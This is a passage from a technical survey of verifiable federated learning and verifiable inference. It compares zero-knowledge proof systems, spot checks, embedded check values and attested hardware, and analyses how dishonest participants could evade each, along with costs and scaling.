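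A participant must commit to its data before training starts, so that it can't invent a new example to suit each round. Without the commitment, it could submit any weights it wants with a valid proof, unless the circuit restricts the range of the data. Suppose the shared weights are (1, 2), the learning rate is 0.1, and the participant wants to submit (4, −2). It invents a single example with features (−30, 40) and label 49. The model predicts 50, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (−30, 40). Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from the weights gives (4, −2), and the participant can prove the step because it is computed correctly.

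Federify trains a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which describes each class by its frequency and by the mean and variance of every feature. Each participant computes these numbers in one pass over its data, encrypts them, and supplies a Groth16 proof that it computed them by training on some dataset and encrypted them correctly. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted results. Several key holders decrypt the total together, and each proves that it did its part correctly.

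Rizzini and colleagues report that checking one participant's proof uses more than 900,000 gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation. The proof and the encrypted update together take up 22 kilobytes. The survey lists no proving time.

The dataset is a secret input to the statement Federify proves, and no commitment fixes it. A participant can therefore invent records to produce almost any result. For instance, it can report a mean blood pressure of 120 with a standard deviation of 10 by using equal numbers of records with the values 110 and 130. The proof rules out little more than impossible results, such as a negative variance.

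### How zkPPFL links its proofs

In zkPPFL, a publisher issues the model and participants train it on their own data. Xing and colleagues divide the training into identical pieces, so all of them can use one circuit and one Groth16 setup. Each piece gets its own proof, and further proofs show that each piece starts from the weights the previous one produced.

To check a Groth16 proof, the verifier first combines the public values a₁, …, a_l into a single group element,

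V = K₀ + a₁·K₁ + … + a_l·K_l,

where K₀, …, K_l are part of the public parameters. In zkPPFL, half of the public values are the weights before the step and half are the weights after it. The training data belong to the secret witness. But publishing the weights after every step would let others reconstruct training examples from the changes, so the trainer hides them as follows:

1. It generates an ordinary Groth16 proof for the step.
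2. It adds a random number tⱼ to each weight aⱼ and publishes only the sum.
3. It replaces K₀ with K₀′ = K₀ − Σⱼ tⱼ·Kⱼ. The noise then cancels, because K₀′ + Σⱼ (aⱼ + tⱼ)·Kⱼ equals V, and the original proof remains valid.
4. It proves that it knows the numbers tⱼ behind K₀′.
5. It proves that the noise on the weights after one step is the same as the noise on the weights before the next.

Suppose a weight is 12 after step 7 and the noise added to it is 30. The trainer publishes the sum, 42, as both the result of step 7 and the starting value of step 8. A cheating trainer could start step 8 from 15 and add noise of 27, which also gives 42. The fifth part prevents this by requiring the noise to be the same in both places. If the published sums and the noise both match, the weights must match too.

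After the last step, each trainer encrypts its final weights and proves that they are the ones from its last training proof. It also adds a random number shared with one neighbour and subtracts one shared with another. These numbers cancel when the smart contract adds the contributions together, so the publisher can decrypt only the total.

### What the 90 seconds cover

Rizzini and colleagues report that proving takes about 90 seconds and checking takes 26 seconds for a small neural network that classifies iris flowers. These times cover one flower in one pass over the data, so the full run of 1,200 passes over 75 flowers needs 90,000 proofs.

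| | Iris classification | House price prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered by one proof | one flower in one pass | one pass over 90 houses |
| Number of proofs | 90,000 | 500 |
| Proving, each | 90 s | 50 s |
| Proving, whole run | 94 days | 7 hours |
| Checking, each | 26 s | 1.6 s |
| Checking, whole run | 27 days | 13 minutes |

Xing and colleagues used a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. The iris run produces 90,000 proofs of 5 kilobytes each, or about 450 megabytes in total. The paper's abstract gives a running time of about a minute if the proofs run in parallel, but that would require one processor per proof, and a single iris proof already takes longer than a minute.

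The trainer has to split the run because of memory. Xing and colleagues estimate that setting up a single circuit for the whole iris run would take at least 30 terabytes and nearly 1,000 days. Using moderately larger pieces speeds up proving but slows down setup. With ten passes per proof instead of one, proving the house price run takes 6.1 hours instead of 7, checking takes less than a minute, and setup takes 87 minutes instead of 8.

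The network's sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is also hard to compute in a circuit. Xing and colleagues replace e⁻ˣ with the first six terms of its Taylor series. This is accurate for small x, but at x = 5 it gives a sigmoid value of −0.09 instead of 0.99. The iris classifier still reached 96% accuracy, the same as with ordinary arithmetic, so errors at large inputs evidently did not reduce accuracy in this test.

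### What a zkPPFL trainer can still fake

Xing and colleagues designed the protocol to deter lazy trainers, who want the reward without doing the work. It does so because generating the proofs takes far longer than the training they would skip. It is less effective against a trainer who wants to damage the model.

As in Federify, the trainer does not commit to its data, so it can use different invented examples in every step. The trick of using a single invented example for the house price model also works here unchanged.

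As Xing and colleagues describe the protocol, it also doesn't verify the weights that training starts from, because noise hides them too and no linking proof covers them. The publisher therefore can't tell whether the trainer started from the shared model, started from a backdoored one, or reused its proofs from the previous round. This would be easy to fix, because the shared model is public and so the first step's starting weights don't need noise.

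The publisher runs the Groth16 setup alone, so it knows the secret numbers that make forgery possible. The proofs can convince the publisher, but the other trainers have to trust it not to help one of them cheat.

### Proving size, registration or accuracy instead

Three systems avoid the work of proving training by proving a simpler property. The table gives their resource use per participant and round, taken from the survey by Rizzini and colleagues. A dash means the survey lists no figure. All the tests ran on laptop processors with 16 gigabytes of memory.

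| System | Statement proved | Model and data | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN | update is within size limits | small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 3.9 s | 18 ms | 1.8 kB |
| ACORN | the same | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 s | 286 ms | 2.0 kB |
| VPFL | data are in the registered set | small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 26 ms | 39 ms | – |
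| VPFL | weights are below a limit | the same | 92 ms | 41 ms | – |
| VerifBFL | model reaches a stated accuracy | small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 82 s | 0.64 s | at most 33 kB |

**ACORN** is for systems in which the server sees only masked updates and learns nothing but their sum. Because the server can't measure individual updates, each participant proves that it masked its update correctly and that the update is within the limits. ACORN uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that needs no trusted setup and suits statements about ranges. The proofs stay short for larger models but take longer to produce, and proving took 226 seconds for a language model trained on Shakespeare.

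A participant can skip training and submit any random vector within the length limit. It can also train honestly and then reverse the sign of every number in its update. The reversed update has the same length as the honest one, so it also meets the limit, but it pushes the shared model away from what the data support.

**VPFL** also uses Bulletproofs, which let each participant prove that its new weights stay below a maximum. Each participant publishes a commitment to its data and can prove to the people who supplied the data that their records are included, so a patient could confirm that a hospital registered her scan. Outsiders can use published commitments to check that the server added the weights correctly.

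Nothing connects the registered data to the weights. A participant could register its real records and then return the shared model unchanged or send made-up weights. The server receives the weights themselves and could check the maximum without a proof, so the range proof mainly helps outsiders, who see only commitments.

**VerifBFL** uses Nova, a folding scheme of the kind described for long training runs. Each step runs one test example through the participant's model, compares the prediction with the label and, if they match, adds one to a counter. The final proof shows what share of the examples the model classified correctly. A separate proof covers the aggregation and took about two seconds for five participants.

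A free-rider can still return the shared model, perhaps with a little noise, and prove that model's accuracy, though Rizzini and colleagues count this proof as a defence against free-riding. If the shared model already classifies 97% of the test images correctly, the copy will pass any threshold below that. Generating the proof takes 82 seconds, but the participant doesn't have to train. Like zkLLMPoT's scores, the proof also doesn't rule out undeclared training data or a backdoor.

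Accuracy tests can also reject models that were trained honestly. A children's hospital that trains correctly on its own scans may produce a model that does worse on adults and so fails a test on scans from all ages.

### A proved filter for outliers

Despite the title of *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux and colleagues prove only the aggregator's filtering and averaging, not local training.

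The filter compares directions. The aggregator adds up all the updates to get a reference u and computes the cosine similarity of each update v,

(u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It removes updates below a threshold and averages the rest. For u = (3, 4), the update (4, 3) scores 0.96, while the reversed update (−4, −3) scores −0.96. The filter would therefore remove the reversed update that passes ACORN's length limit.

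The proof doesn't reveal which updates the aggregator removed, or how many, because an attacker could use that information to craft updates just above the threshold.

A participant can pass this filter without training by working out the previous round's average update from the last two versions of the shared model and submitting that update as its own. Successive average updates often point in similar directions while training is making steady progress.

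In tests with several poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average. Lesaignoux and colleagues report that generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they studied. They chose cosine similarity partly because it needs only sums, products and comparisons, whereas many stronger filters sort the updates, which is much harder to prove.

### ZKSL: different features of the same records

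So far, each participant has had its own records, with the same features as the other participants' records. In *vertical* federated learning, the participants hold different features of the same records. For example, a tax office, a bank and an insurer may hold different data about the same borrowers, while a lender knows which of them failed to repay.

The participants then train different parts of one network. Each feature holder runs its data through its own first layers and sends the result, called an embedding, to the label holder. The label holder combines the embeddings, runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and sends a gradient back to each feature holder. A filter like the one above can't be used because there are no comparable updates to average. A dishonest insurer could send made-up embeddings, and a dishonest lender could return false gradients.

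Zheng, Wei and colleagues, in *ZKSL*, require a proof for each part of a round:

- Each feature holder proves that its embedding comes from its committed data and weights.
- The label holder proves that it computed the loss, the gradients and its own new weights correctly.
- Each feature holder proves that it updated its weights with the gradient it received.

ZKSL uses the PLONK proof system, with a setup that is secure if at least one contributor is honest. PLONK arranges a computation as a table and commits to the table's columns. ZKSL puts the private values in their own columns, so these commitments also fix the data and weights without any hashing inside the circuit. Each layer gets its own proof, and the verifier checks that the committed output of one layer is the committed input of the next. A participant can therefore prove all its layers in parallel.

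#### Checking a lookup with a random vector

When a model takes in categories such as occupations or postcodes, its first layer is often a table with one row of numbers per category. Ordinary software reads only the row it needs. Some proof systems instead multiply the whole table, for each record, by a vector with a 1 in that row's position and zeros elsewhere. For a table of 20,000 rows and 9 columns and a batch of 64 records, that takes 11.5 million multiplications, almost all by zero.

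ZKSL instead uses the idea behind Freivalds' check. It multiplies every row Eᵢ by the same random vector r, which reduces the row to a single number vᵢ = Eᵢ·r. A lookup argument then shows that the index and number of the row the participant used appear together in the list of pairs (i, vᵢ). Suppose row 2 is (3, 1, 4) and r = (5, 2, 7), so v₂ = 45. If the participant used (3, 2, 4) instead, the number would be 47, and the pair (2, 47) is not in the list. A wrong row passes with probability at most 1/p, where p is the size of the field.

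The participant must commit to its table and the rows it used before anyone draws r. If it knew r in advance, it could use (5, −4, 4), which also gives 45.

Reducing the table takes 180,000 multiplications regardless of batch size, and each record adds only nine. For a batch of 64, proving the lookups took 2.6 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for the older method. For a batch of four, it took 2.5 seconds, compared with 4.5.

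#### Training ahead of the proofs

In ZKSL, participants send their results and commitments at once and generate the proofs in the background, because most machines would be idle much of the time if every participant had to wait for a proof before using the other side's results. Training may run ahead of the proofs by at most K rounds. Everyone waits if a proof is missing, and they go back up to K rounds if a proof is invalid.

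For LeNet, a small image network with about 62,000 parameters, this reduced the time per round from 2.75 seconds to 1.39 with K = 1 and 1.27 with K = 2. The total amount of proving stays the same, and the gain comes mainly from both sides proving at the same time. On graphics processors, the data holder's proofs take about 1.0 second per round and the label holder's about 1.5 seconds, so a round now takes roughly as long as the slower side's proofs instead of both sides' combined.

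Rolling back training restores the weights but doesn't undo any loss of privacy. A feature holder may already have used a false gradient and sent a new embedding before the false gradient is discovered, and that embedding could reveal something about the holder's data.

#### Speed and scale

On a 32-core processor, proving one LeNet training step with two images took 11.9 seconds. The largest model tested was a reduced version of VGG11 with 1.4 million parameters, which took 214 seconds per step. In these tests ZKSL was between 1.8 and 10 times faster than Kaizen, though Kaizen produces a single short proof for the whole run. With eight images per step, LeNet took 49 seconds. One pass over the 60,000 images of handwritten digits would thus take

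7,500 × 49 s ≈ 368,000 s, or a little over four days.

On a server with eight graphics processors, proving a round of VGG11 training took the data holder about 7 seconds and the label holder 4 seconds. Checking took 7 milliseconds on each side. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model to predict loan defaults from about 174,000 records. Its accuracy was 99.4%, slightly higher than that of an ordinary version, but it found 98.2% of the defaults, while the ordinary version found all of them.

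ZKSL's threat model allows any group of participants, including the label holder, to collude. Like the other proofs of training, it assumes the committed data are genuine.

### ExclaveFL: attested training in hardware

Hardware can attest the training of much larger models. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by two weaknesses of ordinary trusted execution environments. These environments attest which code they loaded, but not what that code later did with which data. They also usually keep secret keys in protected memory, from which attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets. A participant who steals the key for its connection to the aggregator can send any update while still appearing to run the right code.

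Guo and colleagues therefore propose the *exclave*, an environment that guarantees only that code runs unaltered. It holds no secrets that software could leak, because the signing keys stay in separate hardware. This suits local training, since a participant has no reason to hide its own data from itself.

Every task, such as cleaning data, training, adding noise or averaging, runs in an exclave and produces a signed record with hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor later joins the records wherever the output of one task is the input of another. If a participant skipped the cleaning or trained on different data, or if the aggregator left out an update, the records would not fit together.

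Attestation reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with an unprotected run. Rizzini and colleagues, who call the system by its earlier name, VerifiableFL, report figures for training GPT-2, an older language model, with four participants, ten rounds and H100 graphics processors. Setup took 257 seconds, and the attested training task took 866 seconds per round. The 866 seconds probably include the training itself, because if they were all overhead, a round would last about two hours. If they do include it, the protection adds at most about 100 seconds per round. For comparison, zkPPFL needs 90 seconds to prove one step on one iris flower.

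The auditor has to trust the makers of the processor and its firmware. Exclaves also require small changes to proprietary firmware, which Guo and colleagues could not make themselves, so they measured a variant on existing AMD processors with similar performance but slightly weaker security. A signed record shows only which program ran. Rizzini and colleagues point out that someone still has to read the program to check whether it does what the participants agreed, and that long-term audits depend on the manufacturer's certificates remaining available.

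### How many systems address each claim

Seven of the 13 systems in Rizzini and colleagues' survey use zero-knowledge proofs, and six use trusted hardware. The table splits the earlier counts for the participants' four claims between these two groups and adds three claims about the aggregator. The split is based on the systems for which the survey lists measurements.

| Claim | Systems (of 13) | With proofs | With hardware |
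|---|---|---|---|
| Participant: data binding | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant: training correctness | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Participant: admissibility | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant: freshness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aggregator: admitted the right updates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Aggregator: combined them correctly | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Aggregator: gave everyone the same result | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the counts are strict: the survey doesn't include Li and colleagues' enclave system under data binding, although its participants also commit to their data. ExclaveFL is the only system that appears in every row.

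Of the seven proof-based systems, only zkPPFL and Federify prove training cryptographically, and neither holds the participant to registered data. VPFL does, but it doesn't prove training. So none of the seven shows that an update came from the declared training on registered data. The system by Rückel, Sedlmeir and Hofmann, which is not among the 13 systems compared here, shows this for linear regression.

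## What each approach costs and who pays

The prover does most of the extra work for a zero-knowledge proof, while whoever prepares the data does most of it for embedded check values. In a spot check, the prover saves and commits to its intermediate results, and someone recomputes or proves a small sample of them.

In the table, "embedding in sums" refers to VFL's hidden point, and its figures are for 1.2 million parameters. "Embedding in matrix products" refers to either adding a row and a column of totals or using Freivalds' check, and its figures are for n = 1,000.

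| Approach | One-time setup | Prover's extra work | Verifier's work | Extra data sent | Storage | Loss of accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | none to hours, plus commitments to weights or data | about 40 to 90 times plain inference, thousands of times plain training | milliseconds to seconds per proof | 128 bytes to 135 MB per proof | public parameters, and up to hundreds of GB of memory while proving | mostly under 2 points | everything the proof covers is correct, except with negligible probability |
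| Spot checks | commitment to the data | saving and committing to states, 11–36% of training time in one system | a few hundred steps, however long the run | sampled states or proofs | GB to TB of saved states | none if the checker has the same hardware | false steps that make up a fraction f of the run escape s samples with probability (1 − f)ˢ |
| Embedding in sums | a trusted party hands out secrets | almost none for the aggregator | 1.4 s to encode an update, 0.3 s to check the total | none reported, but four times the update at full precision | 19 MB of check numbers | about 1 point | the total is correct if nobody leaks the secrets |
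| Embedding in matrix products | none | 0.2% | 3 to 4 million operations, against a billion | 0.1–0.2% | almost none | under half a point in Slalom | one product is correct; plain totals catch only faults, secret random coefficients also catch cheating |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they show only orders of magnitude. Rizzini and colleagues consider a strict comparison of federated systems impossible, because test conditions vary widely and many papers leave out important measurements. Even figures for the same system can differ. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran the public version of zkLLM and estimated 25.5 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM's developers had reported about 13 minutes for a model nearly twice that size, on a different type of graphics card. *zkLLMPoT* reports an even larger effect, with slowdowns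 of up to 70 times when other programs shared the graphics processor.

### Where the costs of a proof arise

Matrix products can take the smallest share of proving time. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that proving a guarantee about a small ReLU network with three layers of 20 neurons took 45 seconds, of which lookups took 43.6 seconds, commitments 0.9 and matrix products 0.35.

The step that takes the most time varies more in larger systems. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that it depends on the proof system and the length of the input. They count commitments separately from *openings*, in which the prover shows what value a committed polynomial takes at a given point. For a fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, openings took 47% of VeriLoRA's proving time with 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048. In zkLLM, recomputing the model in field arithmetic took the most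 time at 2,048 tokens, at 44%. In Expander, a prover based on sum-check, the sum-checks took 80–85% of the time, and commitments and openings together took at most 5.5%.

Some of the proving time is fixed. VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the model's weights regardless of input length, while the time for opening intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds as inputs grew. The whole proof took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048, so the time per token fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds. A provider can therefore reduce the time per token by proving long inputs, or many requests together.

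The choice of commitment shifts the burden between the parties. On a single transformer block, Xia and colleagues found that hash-based commitments cut proving time by about a third and checking time by about 60% compared with elliptic-curve ones, but made the proof seven times larger. Part of the difference comes from the smaller field the hash-based version used. Recursion moves work from the verifier to the prover, as in Kaizen.

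The prover may also have to buy a larger machine. A VeriLoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens used up to 56 gigabytes of graphics memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of main memory to prove 1,024 tokens of a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

### What embedding and spot checks cost

Suppose a client wants a server to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, and adds a row of totals to the first and a column of totals to the second. The server then does 1,001 × 1,000 × 1,001 multiplications instead of a billion, an increase of 0.2%. The client does about two million additions to prepare the totals and another two million to check the result. Each input matrix grows by 0.1% and the product by 0.2%.

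The extra row and column increase the server's work by a larger percentage when the batch is small. With the same 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, they add 1.7% for 64 inputs and double the work for a single input. Freivalds' check adds nothing to the server's work.

Preparing secret values can take as much work as the outsourced computation. In *Maverick* (2026), a client hides a vector x by adding a mask x′, then sends the masked vector to a server, which multiplies it by a matrix M. The client needs to know Mx′ to recover Mx from the answer. If x′ is completely random, computing Mx′ takes as long as computing Mx. *Maverick* proposes building the masks from an error-correcting code, so that they look random but take the client less work to multiply by M.

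VFL's preparation consists of interpolation. With m = 4, Fu and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per round to encode an update, 0.3 seconds to check the total and 1 second to decode it. With m = 8, these times rose to 4.9, 0.6 and 4.4 seconds. A larger m protects the updates by making the secret points harder to guess, but it doesn't make a forged total easier to detect.

Each participant also stores its own check numbers and the total of everyone's, each as large as the model. Together they take 19 megabytes for a model with 1.2 million 64-bit parameters. Storing new numbers for each of 400 rounds would take 7.6 gigabytes, so it is better to derive them from a seed. After 400 rounds, accuracy was about 94%, compared with 95% for ordinary federated learning.

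Rounding can also make honest work fail a check. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (2024) masks updates with pairs of random numbers that have a fixed product. If the product is 1 and one number is 3, the other is 1/3, and storing it as 0.333 gives a product of 0.999. An error of 0.001 in each of a million terms can add up to 1,000. Exact field arithmetic avoids this problem, but participants have to round their numbers before they start.

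Storage is often the largest burden of a spot check. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passing between blocks of the network and later recomputes some blocks in trusted hardware. The system increased training time by 11–36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

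### How proof systems scale

Korneev and Ramon compare general-purpose proof systems by how the resources they need grow with the size of the computation. In this selection, C is the number of gates in the circuit and N is the length of the input. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Proof system | Public parameters | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16, PLONK, Sonic | C | C log C | N | constant |
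| Bulletproofs | C | C | C | log C |
| Dory | C | C | log C | log C |
| Supersonic | constant | C log C | log C | log C |
| Dew | constant | C² | log C | constant |

For federated learning, Korneev and Ramon care most about checking time and proof size, which they think should grow no faster than log C. A participant proves only its own work but may have to check proofs from everyone else. With Bulletproofs, a hospital that checks nine others would do work proportional to the training of all nine. Setup matters less because it happens only once. Parameters that work for just one circuit are enough, since the participants agree on the model before they start.

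Among systems whose proofs grow at most logarithmically, only Supersonic and Dew combine short proofs and fast checking with parameters of constant size. However, Dew's proving time grows with the square of the circuit's size, so a million gates require on the order of a trillion operations. This comparison leaves out hash-based proofs like Sable's because they grow faster, although Sable handles far larger models than most systems.

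### How many steps to put in one proof

With systems like Groth16, a prover can cover a long training run with many small proofs or a few large ones. Proofs that cover more steps need larger public parameters, but there are fewer proofs to store. Korneev and Ramon derive the number of steps per proof that minimises total storage.

Suppose a run has n steps and each proof covers k of them. A proof takes up b bytes regardless of k. If c is the size of the circuit for one step and a is the number of bytes of parameters per unit of circuit, the parameters take up akc bytes. There are n/k proofs, so the total is

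S(k) = akc + nb/k.

The derivative is ac − nb/k². It is negative for small k and positive for large k, so the total is smallest where the derivative is zero:

k = √(nb/(ac)).

At this point, the parameters and the proofs take the same amount of space. If the formula gives less than 1 or more than n, the best choice is 1 or n, respectively. Otherwise, the prover compares the whole numbers on either side of the result.

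Suppose a run has n = 1,000,000 steps, with proofs of b = 1 kB and parameters of ac = 1 MB per step. Then k = √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and the best whole number is 32.

| Steps per proof | Number of proofs | Parameters | All proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 MB | 1,000 MB | 1,001 MB |
| 32 | 31,250 | 32 MB | 31 MB | 63 MB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 MB | 1 MB | 1,001 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 TB | 1 kB | 1 TB |

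If ten participants each train for a million steps, they can all use the same parameters, but an archive has to hold ten times as many proofs. The best k then rises to 100 and total storage to 200 MB. Keeping k at 32 would take 345 MB.

The result changes little if proofs grow logarithmically. For steps of a million gates, where the proof of a single step is again 1 kB, the best k is about 34. If the parameters have a constant size, as with Supersonic and Dew, it is best to use a single proof for the whole run.

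The rule counts only storage, but a prover may not have enough memory for 32 steps at once and would then have to use smaller groups. The rule also counts the full parameters as storage for everyone, although someone who only checks Groth16 proofs needs just the small part that relates to the public values. A recursive proof avoids the choice of group size, because the prover always works on one step at a time and ends with one proof.

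### More participants, more checks

Adding participants increases the time each one spends on checking, but not the time it spends on proving. If everyone checks everyone else, ten participants make 90 checks per round and 1,000 participants make almost a million.

At zkDL's speed of 0.19 seconds per step, checking one participant's 100 steps takes 19 seconds. If ten hospitals check one another's work, each would spend about three minutes per round. With 1,000 participants, each would spend more than five hours. Recursive proofs that take 0.1 seconds to check would reduce that to 100 seconds. The participants could also leave the checking to the aggregator, but then they would have to trust its result.

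VFL's check takes the same time for any number of participants, but it covers only the sum. Proving the same sum takes much longer. Rizzini and colleagues report that in zkFL, a system for proving aggregation, the aggregator took 15 minutes to prove one round with 32 participants and the image network ResNet18, and checking the proof took 7.5 minutes. For the larger ResNet50, the times were 55 and 27 minutes. Both networks are much larger than the one in VFL's test, which explains part of the difference between the two systems. But outsiders can verify zkFL's proof too, and it doesn't depend on secrets that a participant could leak.

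Extra traffic matters mainly when it grows with both the number of participants and the size of the model. A participant with ten million weights already sends 40 megabytes per round, so a proof of a few kilobytes adds very little. But Korneev and Ramon list three protocols, DEVA, NIVA and FedTrust, in which each participant's traffic is proportional to the number of participants multiplied by the model size. With ten participants and the same model, that is about 400 megabytes each.

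### A client renting a server

A client that outsources training usually has the data and needs to convince only itself. A spot check fits this case best if the client mainly wants to know that the server did the work it was paid for. In the CIFAR-10 example, the client repeats 299 of the 78,200 steps on the same kind of hardware as the server and can check the results against the commitments. For a network with ten million weights, the server must send about 12 gigabytes of saved weights, one set for each sampled step.

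This check would probably miss a backdoor planted in a single step. A client worried about sabotage needs a proof of the whole run or trusted hardware. For a network this small, though, a client with a suitable processor could repeat the training.

A client that rents a closed model can't repeat any of the work, so it needs a zero-knowledge proof. The provider does the proving and will presumably charge for it. Proving every answer at 50 times the cost of plain inference would make the service about 51 times as expensive to run. The provider could instead commit to every answer and prove a random 1% of them, which would add only about 50% to the running cost. If a tenth of the answers came from a smaller model, a random sample of 29 answers would reveal this with 95% probability.

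*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a way to check a sample of the computation behind a single answer. The provider commits to the output of every neuron and reveals only the values needed for the client's test. This takes far less work than a full proof, but it discloses those values to the client.

A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the closed model is as large as advertised. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can choose weights that reduce a large network to a much smaller computation. For example, half of the layers might pass their input on unchanged. The architecture and number of parameters would still be as declared, and every proof would be valid. The client should also test the quality of the answers.

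### Ten hospitals

Hospitals that train on private data need proofs or trusted hardware, because embedded check values can't test a participant's own training. With proofs, every hospital, even an honest one, has to do the extra computation to generate its own.

In the X-ray example, each hospital takes 5,000 training steps. Proving them would take about 72 minutes at zkDL's speed and 76 days at Kaizen's. Real X-ray networks would probably take longer, since both systems ran on small images. If the hospitals prove only ten random steps out of every 100, zkDL's proving time falls to about seven minutes, but a single harmful step could easily go undetected.

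A proof of training tied to registered data is therefore the best fit for small models, with sampling if proving every step takes too long. For large models, only trusted hardware, as used in ExclaveFL, is practical so far.

A trusted setup is acceptable here because modern versions are secure if at least one contributor is honest, so a hospital that contributes only has to trust itself. The hospitals also have little need for a blockchain. Korneev and Ramon note that such projects usually have at least one party that wants the result and can run the server, whereas on a blockchain many machines repeat the same computation.

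Korneev and Ramon advise against assuming that everyone is honest, even though the hospitals know one another and can be held liable, because a protocol that withstands cheating also discourages it.

### A public network that outsiders must audit

An outside auditor needs non-interactive proofs that anyone can check, because neither VFL nor an interactive proof can convince an outsider. Proofs without a trusted setup are preferable, since the auditor cannot know whether any contributor to a setup was honest.

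Recursive proofs fit this case best because there may be many participants and rounds. If a smart contract checks every proof separately, the total fee rises with the number of proofs. At Federify's rate, 1,000 participants would use more than 900 million gas per round. Rizzini and colleagues suggest combining many proofs into one before the blockchain checks it, or checking the proofs on a specialised chain with lower fees.

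Someone still has to produce the proofs, which limits such networks to small models. For a larger model, participants could commit to all their steps and prove only a publicly chosen random sample of them. Outsiders could check these proofs too, but the guarantee would be weaker. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer of attested hardware could rely on that instead.

### Combining methods

A system can use different methods for different layers of a network. In *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), the prover commits to the output of each layer and then proves that layer separately. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the commitments link the proofs.

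The same structure would allow a cheap check for the linear layers and a zero-knowledge proof for the rest:

1. The prover commits to the input and output of every layer.
2. The verifier draws a random vector and applies Freivalds' check to each matrix product.
3. The prover supplies proofs for ReLU, softmax and rounding, which refer to the same commitments.

The saving is limited because a good proof system already handles matrix products efficiently. For two of the models in *zkLLMPoT*, all the matrix products, including those in attention, took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the proving time. Even if checking them took no time, proving would be at most about 1.4 times faster. The verifier would also have to see the matrices, which is impossible if they contain private data or secret weights.

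Combining methods saves much more work with a general circuit. VeriML places Freivalds' check inside the circuit, which cuts the constraints for multiplying two hidden 1,000-by-1,000 matrices from a billion to about three million.

If the server has an enclave, the enclave can compute the nonlinear steps, as in Slalom, so those steps don't need a cryptographic proof.

Federated systems can also use one method for the participants and another for the aggregator. Each hospital could prove that it trained correctly, and VFL could check the total. But the hospitals would have to prove that they encoded the same updates that their training produced. Otherwise, a hospital could prove an honest update of 12 and submit 21 to the aggregator, and both checks would pass. Pedersen commitments prevent this with little extra work, because the proof of training refers to a commitment to the update, and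 anyone can add up the commitments to check the total.
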